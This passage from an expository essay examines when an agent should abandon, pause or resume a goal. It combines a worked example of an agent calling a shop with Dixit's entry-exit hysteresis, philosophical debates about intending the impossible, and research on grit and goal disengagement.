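Suppose that each night an open shop has a 1% chance of closing and a closed one has a 4% chance of reopening. In the long run, the shop is open 80% of the time, which matches Willie's starting credence of 0.8. As before, an open shop answers three calls in ten. One evening Willie calls 12 times, gets no answer, and stops with a credence of 0.052 that the shop is open.

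By the next evening, there are two ways for the shop to be open. It may have been open already and stayed open, or it may have been closed and reopened. Willie's credence should therefore be

> 0.052 × 0.99 + 0.948 × 0.04 ≈ 0.09

If a closed shop reopens with probability a each night and an open one closes with probability b, the general formula is

> credence after t nights = s + (r − s)(1 − a − b)ᵗ

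where r is the credence when Willie stopped calling and s = a/(a + b) is the share of the time that the shop is open in the long run.

| Days since the 12 failed calls | Credence if the shop can't change | Credence if it can |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The effect of the failures halves about every two weeks, so after 100 days Willie should be almost as confident as if it had never called.

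The failed calls still suggest that the shop is closed tonight, but not that the owner will never have a beer, because a closed shop will probably reopen within a month. An agent with a persistent goal and no deadline should therefore suspend the goal and try again later rather than drop it, however many calls fail in one evening.

### Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting

If Willie uses the same threshold for stopping and restarting, it will keep switching between the two. With a beer worth 100 and calls that cost 2, the threshold is 0.067. Willie stops when its credence is 0.052, but the next evening its credence is 0.09, so it starts again. One failed call lowers the credence to 0.065, and it stops. The evening after that, it makes two calls and stops again. This continues every evening while the shop stays closed.

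If restarting has no cost, this may do little harm, since Willie is just spreading out its calls. But an agent usually has to put aside other work, set up equipment or ask people for help before it can restart. Suppose restarting costs Willie 10. The single call on the second evening gains only about 0.7 on average after subtracting the cost of the call, so restarting to make it would lose Willie about 9.3 on average.

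Willie should restart only when a new round of calls is worth at least 10. If we count only the calls it makes that evening, this requires a credence of about 0.23, which Willie reaches after six days. Once it has started, it can't get the 10 back, so it should keep calling until its credence falls below 0.067. When its credence is between these two thresholds, it continues what it was already doing.

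Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, works out this reasoning for a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price of its product changes at random. The firm should enter at one price and leave at a lower one. Suppose it costs 10 a year to make the product, 100 to enter the market and 40 to leave, and the interest rate is 5%. The entry price should be above 15, which is the production cost plus the 5 a year in interest on the entry cost. The exit price should be below 8, which is the production cost minus the 2 a year in interest on the exit cost.

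The gap is this wide because the price may soon move back. A firm that enters at 15 may regret it if the price drops the next month, whereas a firm that waits can still enter later. A firm that leaves at 8 would have to pay the entry cost again if the price recovered, so it may be better to accept losses for a while. The firm's behaviour depends on its history as well as on the current price. At a price of 12, a firm that is already in the market stays, and one outside it stays out. Economists call this *hysteresis*, and Dixit finds that even small entry and exit costs can produce a lot of it. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) offers this as an explanation of why real firms often keep operating at a loss for long periods.

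Dixit's firm earns money for as long as it operates, but Willie gains nothing from its calls until one succeeds. In this respect, Willie is more like a company doing research. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) studies a research project whose outcome is unpredictable. As in Dixit's model, the firm should wait before it starts. But the firm may also be right to abandon the project early, sometimes while it still expects to make a profit.

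Willie's case suggests one possible reason. At a credence of 0.07, another call is barely worth making. But if the owner doesn't mind waiting, Willie can pause and call a week later, when the shop is much more likely to be open. The stopping threshold should therefore be higher when waiting does little harm and lower when restarting would be difficult, but always below the threshold for restarting.

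### The evidence an agent doesn't get

When Willie stops calling the shop, it also stops learning whether anyone answers, so if it wrongly believes that it can't get a beer, it may never find out. The opposite mistake is easier to correct, because Willie would keep trying and its failures would gradually change its mind.

A reconsideration condition is enough only if the agent will learn of the change without checking for it. Alice's assistant will notice when her budget goes up because it handles her accounts, but Willie won't notice that the shop has reopened unless somebody mentions it or Willie goes to look. For goals like Willie's, the condition should include a date on which to check again, even if the agent has heard nothing.

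A new attempt is worth making only if its expected benefit outweighs the resources it takes, including any needed to start again. If nothing can have changed, waiting doesn't help. A call that wasn't worth making last night won't be worth making next year, unless calls become easier to make or the beer becomes more valuable. If things can change, the agent should wait until success again seems likely enough to justify another attempt, and longer still if delay does little harm.

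A small check can be worth making much sooner than a full attempt. Suppose Willie can look out of the window to see for certain whether the shop is open, and looking subtracts 1 from its payoff. If the shop is open, Willie can call until somebody answers, which gains about 83 on average after subtracting the calls and the 10 for starting again. On the day after its failures, Willie's credence that the shop is open is 0.09, so looking is worth about 7.5 before subtracting the 1. Willie should therefore look every evening, although it shouldn't call for almost a week unless it sees that the shop is open.

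Often the agent doesn't know whether its goal can become reachable again. Suppose Willie thinks that if the shop was closed on the first evening, there is a 50% chance that it had closed for good. Willie's credence then recovers more slowly, so it should wait 13 days before its next round of calls, not six. If that round fails too, the shop is more likely to have closed for good, and Willie should wait another 20 days. After another failed round or two, Willie's credence will never get back to 0.23, however long it waits. Willie should then stop calling unless it hears news of the shop.

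## Can it be reasonable to pursue a goal one believes impossible?

In the logics of intention, realism requires an agent to drop a goal as soon as it believes the goal is impossible. People don't always behave this way, and some philosophers think they don't have to. Ludwig (1995) argues in *Trying the Impossible* that people can try to do things they believe impossible, fully intend to succeed, and have good reasons for trying.

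### How much confidence does an intention need?

Most philosophers who write about intention think it requires some belief about success, but they disagree about how much. The strictest view is that intending to do something *is* believing, on the basis of your practical reasoning, that you will do it. Schwenkler's *Intention as Belief* defends this view, which he developed with Berislav Marušić. If somebody asks whether you'll be at a conference in February, you consider the reasons for going. Your answer, "I'm going", then expresses both a belief and an intention.

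Brunero's *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality* discusses cases that seem to count against the view that intending to do something requires believing one will do it. A man intends to lift a heavy log off his porch but has no idea whether he can. An amateur basketball player intends to score from half-court without believing that she will.

Robert Audi holds that intending to do something requires only a belief that success is more likely than not. Brunero points out that this gives odd results for free throws. Shaquille O'Neal and Wilt Chamberlain made just over half of theirs, so they could intend to score. Ben Wallace made 42%, so if he knew his record, he could only hope to score, although all three presumably aimed at the basket in much the same way.

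The philosopher Jay Wallace requires even less, only a belief that success is possible. Brunero doubts that this belief is necessary, because you can intend to go shopping tonight without knowing whether the only mall in town is open. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, discusses a condition that allows such cases. The condition is only that you can't intend to do something while believing that you won't, or probably won't, do it.

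The table shows whether someone can have an intention under each condition, depending on what she thinks of her chances.

| Condition | Believes she will succeed | Thinks success is just more likely than not | Has no idea whether she can succeed | Thinks she will probably fail | Believes success is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes she will succeed | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Believes success is more likely than not | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
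| Believes success is possible | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Doesn't believe she will (probably) fail | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| No condition (Ludwig) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third condition resembles single-minded commitment, because an agent with no opinion doesn't meet it. The fourth is closer to a persistent goal, since an agent with no opinion can carry on. Only Ludwig allows an intention in the last column.

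Mele uses Gregory Kavka's "toxin puzzle" to support a belief condition on intention. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it, and you'll have the money before the time comes. Forming the intention seems very hard, and Mele suggests this is partly because you know you won't drink the toxin.

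He then imagines Ted, who is convinced that an evil genius will make him drink any nonlethal toxin nearby. Ted has no more reason to drink it than you have, but he expects to drink it anyway, so perhaps he can form the intention and win the money. If so, expecting to do something can make it possible to intend to do it, even without a reason.

### Ludwig's cases

Ludwig describes an office worker who has never played softball and believes he can't hit a ball 50 metres. A friend insists he could if he tried. To prove the friend wrong, the man swings as hard as he can, and the ball flies 55 metres. He can repeat the feat, so it wasn't luck. Ludwig concludes that the man hit the ball that far intentionally, and therefore intended to, while believing he couldn't.

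The last step assumes that anyone who does something intentionally also intends to do it, which not all philosophers accept. But Ludwig has another argument that doesn't need it. The friend challenged the man to *try* to hit the ball 50 metres, and pretending to try wouldn't have met the challenge. If people couldn't try to do what they believed impossible, the man couldn't have accepted the challenge, yet he obviously could.

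*Impossible Intentions* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, 2021) describes another of Ludwig's cases, from 1992. A driver whose car is blocking an angry neighbour believes the battery is dead but turns the key to pacify the neighbour.

One could reply that people who try such things don't really believe success is impossible. Suppose a spectator at a basketball game can win $10,000 by scoring from half-court. She may say "That's impossible", but if she gives herself even one chance in a thousand, the shot is worth $10 on average. She has a good reason to throw, and we don't need to suppose she believes the shot is impossible.

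This works for the spectator but not for the driver, because his reason for turning the key doesn't depend on the car starting. Ludwig says that the usual point of trying is to succeed, but that people sometimes have other reasons. We can add these to the formula for the giving-up threshold. Let w be what an attempt is worth even if it fails. As before, c is the cost of an attempt, V is the value of success, and q is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the goal is reachable. Then

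> giving-up threshold = (c − w) / (qV)

If the driver loses 1 by turning the key and gains 50 by calming the neighbour, the threshold is below zero, so even a credence of zero won't make him stop. He will still stop eventually, because w falls from 50 as the neighbour calms down, and by the tenth turn the neighbour is probably as calm as he will get.

Ludwig takes an example from Lawrence Sargent Hall's short story "The Ledge", in which a fisherman is stranded with his son and nephew on a rock off the coast of Maine as the tide rises. The fisherman wedges his feet into a crevice and lifts his son onto his shoulders. Ludwig says that the fisherman knows he and his son will both drown, but is still trying to save him. Ludwig thinks it would be wrong to say that the fisherman is only going through the motions or only trying to keep the boy alive a little longer.

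The expected-value reply is more convincing here than Ludwig allows. The fisherman tells his son that if he falls, the boy should kick off his boots and swim for the island, which suggests he hasn't ruled out the boy's survival. When a child's life is at stake, even a tiny chance justifies any effort. But Ludwig's reading is also possible, and few people would call the fisherman unreasonable even if he had been certain the boy would die.

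### What counts as trying

The philosopher Fred Adams objected that if belief doesn't limit what people can try to do, any action could be an attempt at anything, so somebody typing at a desk could be trying to fly across the Atlantic.

Ludwig answers that an action counts as trying to reach a goal only if the agent thinks of it as the kind of action designed to reach that goal. He compares this with a defective wrench, which is still a wrench if a few changes would make it work, while a steel ball the same factory made by mistake is not. Similarly, turning the key can count as trying to start a car even when you think the battery is too weak, because only a small change to the world as you see it would make the action work. If you think the car has no engine, turning the key probably isn't trying to start it.

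Ludwig adds that an agent who is trying to reach a goal must normally choose the most effective means it believes it has. Suppose you have 30 minutes to get to a lecture. Driving will certainly get you there in time, while running might not. If you set out on foot, you aren't trying to be on time, even if you say you are. He thinks this requirement applies to hopeless goals too. Someone could be trying to end world hunger by giving $30 to UNICEF, but not by making coffee in her kitchen.

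So even Ludwig's agents can run out of ways to try. If Willie believes the shop has closed, calling it may still count as trying to order a beer. But if Willie believes there are no shops, breweries or telephones, it is hard to think of anything Willie could do that would count as trying.

### Do these people intend only to try?

Another way to keep a belief condition is to say that the driver intends only to *try* to start the car, which he knows he can do. The philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested this for difficult actions in general.

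Brunero objects that saying the agent intends only to try changes what the agent ought to do. Suppose the man with the log believes he can lift it only if he bends his knees. If he intends to lift it but doesn't intend to bend his knees, he is making a mistake. But he may not need to bend his knees to *try* to lift it, since he once tried with straight legs and failed. So if he intends only to try, we can't explain his mistake.

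Harman's side could answer with Ludwig's rule about effective means. If trying requires using the best means you know of, then a man who knows he should bend his knees and doesn't isn't trying. His earlier attempt counted as trying because he hadn't known this or had forgotten it. But Ludwig also holds that you can't try to do something without intending to do it. If that is right, nobody can carry out an intention to try without also intending to succeed, and the suggestion doesn't avoid the problem.

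In their first experiment, Buckwalter and colleagues asked 540 members of the public about characters such as a lifeguard who says that saving a swimmer is impossible but that she will do it. Participants' average agreement that the character intended to succeed was 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.32 when the character thought success was possible.

In the second experiment, with 290 people, the wording of the answer options made a large difference. Sabrina, a physicist, believes a mathematical proof is impossible to solve but says she will solve it. When people chose between "does intend" and "does not intend", 94% said she did intend to solve it. When they chose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends", 46% said she actually did. In a third experiment, with 140 people, Sabrina also cancels all her other work to concentrate on the proof, and 82%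 said she actually intended to solve it.

These results suggest that most people find nothing contradictory in intending the impossible. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't show that such intentions are rational. They also note that people may not fully accept that an outcome in a story is impossible. In the last two experiments, the researchers excluded participants who gave the wrong answer about what Sabrina believed.

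The two readings lead to different rules for stopping. If the driver's goal is that the car start, believing the battery is dead is not enough for him to drop it, and we need another account of when he should stop. If his goal is that the neighbour calm down, the usual conditions apply, and he stops when the neighbour is calm or when he believes that nothing will calm the neighbour.

For a designer, the second reading seems better, regardless of what "intend" really means. The softball player wants to fail, because he is trying to show his friend that he can't hit the ball that far. If we gave a robot his goal, it would be better to define it as "the friend has seen a real attempt" than as "the ball goes 50 metres". The robot could then believe that the hit was impossible and still have a goal it could reach.

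Ludwig's argument gives no reason to continue when success is the only point of trying. He says he never claimed that one could rationally try to do the impossible without a reason for trying. If Willie believes that no beer will ever arrive, and nobody gains anything from watching Willie look for one, it should stop looking.

### Demanding more evidence before giving up

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, make a weaker claim that applies to many more goals. In their view, a person can commit to a goal only if she believes success is possible, but she may reasonably demand more evidence than an observer would before concluding that she cannot reach it.

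Morton and Paul discuss people who give up on a goal they still value. An athlete who takes up coaching after another hamstring injury may have concluded that she won't succeed, rather than given in to temptation. Willpower, the ability to resist temptation, therefore doesn't fully explain why some people keep going. Morton and Paul argue that grit is partly a way of responding to evidence.

Losing confidence can also change what people want. A doctoral student who gets bad feedback may lose hope of succeeding and then decide that scholarship was never worthwhile, so that she appears only to have lost interest in her goal. Morton and Paul call this "sour grapes", after the political theorist Jon Elster's book of that name.

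Their argument for demanding more evidence has four steps:

1. Difficult long-term goals bring setbacks, and setbacks are real evidence of failure. Most successful novelists had many rejections, but so did far more people who never succeeded.
2. Someone who switches as soon as another option looks better will rarely finish anything difficult, unless she is lucky enough to meet few obstacles.
3. The evidence about such goals is often inconclusive, so two rational people can draw different conclusions from it.
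4. When several ways of responding to evidence are equally acceptable as ways of finding the truth, a person may adopt one that helps her reach her goals.

The third step is controversial. Some philosophers hold that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational attitude. If they are right, an observer and a committed student with the same evidence should always agree, and the argument fails.

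Willie's calls show how much difference a stricter standard makes. Suppose an observer concludes that the shop has closed when the odds reach 20 to 1, while Willie waits until they reach 100 to 1. If an open shop answers three calls in ten, the observer needs 13 failed calls and Willie needs 17. If it answers only one in ten, the observer needs 42 and Willie needs 57. A stricter standard therefore matters most when each setback is weak evidence, as it often is for a writer or a doctoral student.

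Morton and Paul reject two simpler ways to justify perseverance. One is to refuse to reconsider, but a runner who never enters a race or a writer who never asks for feedback won't learn what to improve. The other comes from Marušić, who argues that if an action is up to you and you have sincerely resolved to do it, you should believe that you will do it, regardless of the statistics. Morton and Paul reply that a new doctoral student can't know whether finishing is up to her, and that her setbacks are evidence about whether it is.

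They also hold that a way of responding to evidence must be acceptable as a way of finding the truth before its usefulness can count. Someone who can continue only by deluding herself should therefore quit. They add that grit may be a bad policy for people in poverty or facing severe discrimination, who may do better by responding more quickly to new evidence. One reason might be that losing several years to a failed project would harm them more than it would harm others.

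### Is this wishful thinking?

Morton and Paul argue that a student can require unusually strong evidence before believing bad news about her chances without simply believing what suits her. She doesn't conclude that she'll succeed because thinking so would help her. Usefulness affects only how strong the evidence must be, and people already vary that standard for practical reasons. You would want better evidence that the bank was open if missing it would be a disaster than if it hardly mattered.

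This answer is only partly satisfying. In the bank example, you become more careful to avoid a serious mistake. The student also risks a serious mistake if she continues for years without success, so she has reason to heed bad news as well as to resist it. Her policy of not lowering her expectations after one rejection would look less like wishful thinking if she also didn't raise them after one compliment.

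*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises the different problem of how to reconcile a person's reasoning before and after she commits to a goal. Suppose a student is deciding whether to start a doctorate and knows that she will probably fail her first two exams. By ordinary standards, failing both would mean that she should leave. But if she enrols and fails both, the stricter standard may mean that she should stay. It isn't clear which judgement she should use when deciding whether to enrol.

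A person might avoid both problems by keeping her beliefs the same and changing how she acts on them. Catherine Rioux's *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2022) describes something close to this. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, people can persevere through a kind of hope that involves paying attention to the chance of success and being more willing to take risks for it. On this approach, the student can agree with an observer about her chances and still decide that they are good enough for her. Similarly, the value of a beer can affect when Willie stops calling without affecting what it believes about the shop.

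### When expecting to fail causes failure

Sometimes a belief about success changes the chance of success. Morton and Paul describe a study by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker, who gave people a test of spatial reasoning on which men usually do better than women. When everyone had to answer every question, the difference almost disappeared. Morton and Paul take this as evidence that low confidence can hurt performance by making people give up more easily. They also discuss the idea that negative stereotypes harm performance by causing self-doubt, but note that other researchers question whether the original experiments on stereotypes can be replicated.

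Suppose a student's chance of passing an exam depends on what she expects. The table shows which expectation would be accurate in each of three cases.

| Chance if she expects to pass | Chance if she expects to fail | Accurate expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | "I'll probably pass" |
| 60% | 10% | Either |
| 30% | 10% | "I'll probably fail" |

In the second case, she can't work out what to expect from the evidence alone, because her chance of passing depends on what she expects. She should expect to pass, if she can. That expectation will be accurate once she has it, so it isn't wishful thinking. In the third case, optimism would triple her chance of passing but would still be mistaken.

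Morton and Paul doubt that self-fulfilling optimism plays much of a role in grit, because believing that you'll succeed is rarely enough to make it true. Pessimism fulfills itself more easily. Someone who concludes that she can't finish a novel will probably stop writing it, which ensures that she doesn't finish. If she could have finished, she will never see the evidence that her conclusion was wrong.

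As in the smoker's case, an agent can avoid part of this problem by asking how likely it is to succeed *if it keeps trying*. The remaining part is that self-doubt may also make the attempt worse. A robot whose calls work equally well whatever it expects has only the part that the question avoids.

### Are people better off when they give up?

Psychologists such as Carsten Wrosch study *goal disengagement*, the withdrawal of effort and commitment from a goal. In their surveys, people who say they easily let go of goals they can't reach tend to report somewhat better well-being. The review of 235 studies that Nautilus described likewise favoured adjusting a goal that proves difficult.

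Even a strong correlation wouldn't show when to quit. These questionnaires cover goals that people already regard as unreachable, so they don't test whether those judgments are correct. The cause may also run the other way, since someone who is happy and has plenty of other things to do may find it easier to let a goal go. And people can feel better after wrongly judging a goal unreachable, as a novelist may be relieved to give up a book that she would have finished in another month.

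An experiment that randomly assigned people to give up or continue could show whether giving up affects well-being, but its average result could still mislead. Suppose 100 people give up a goal. The goal was unreachable for 80 of them, and giving up raises their well-being by 2 points. The other 20 would have succeeded, and giving up lowers their well-being by 3 points. Well-being rises by 1 point on average, even though one in five people should have kept going.
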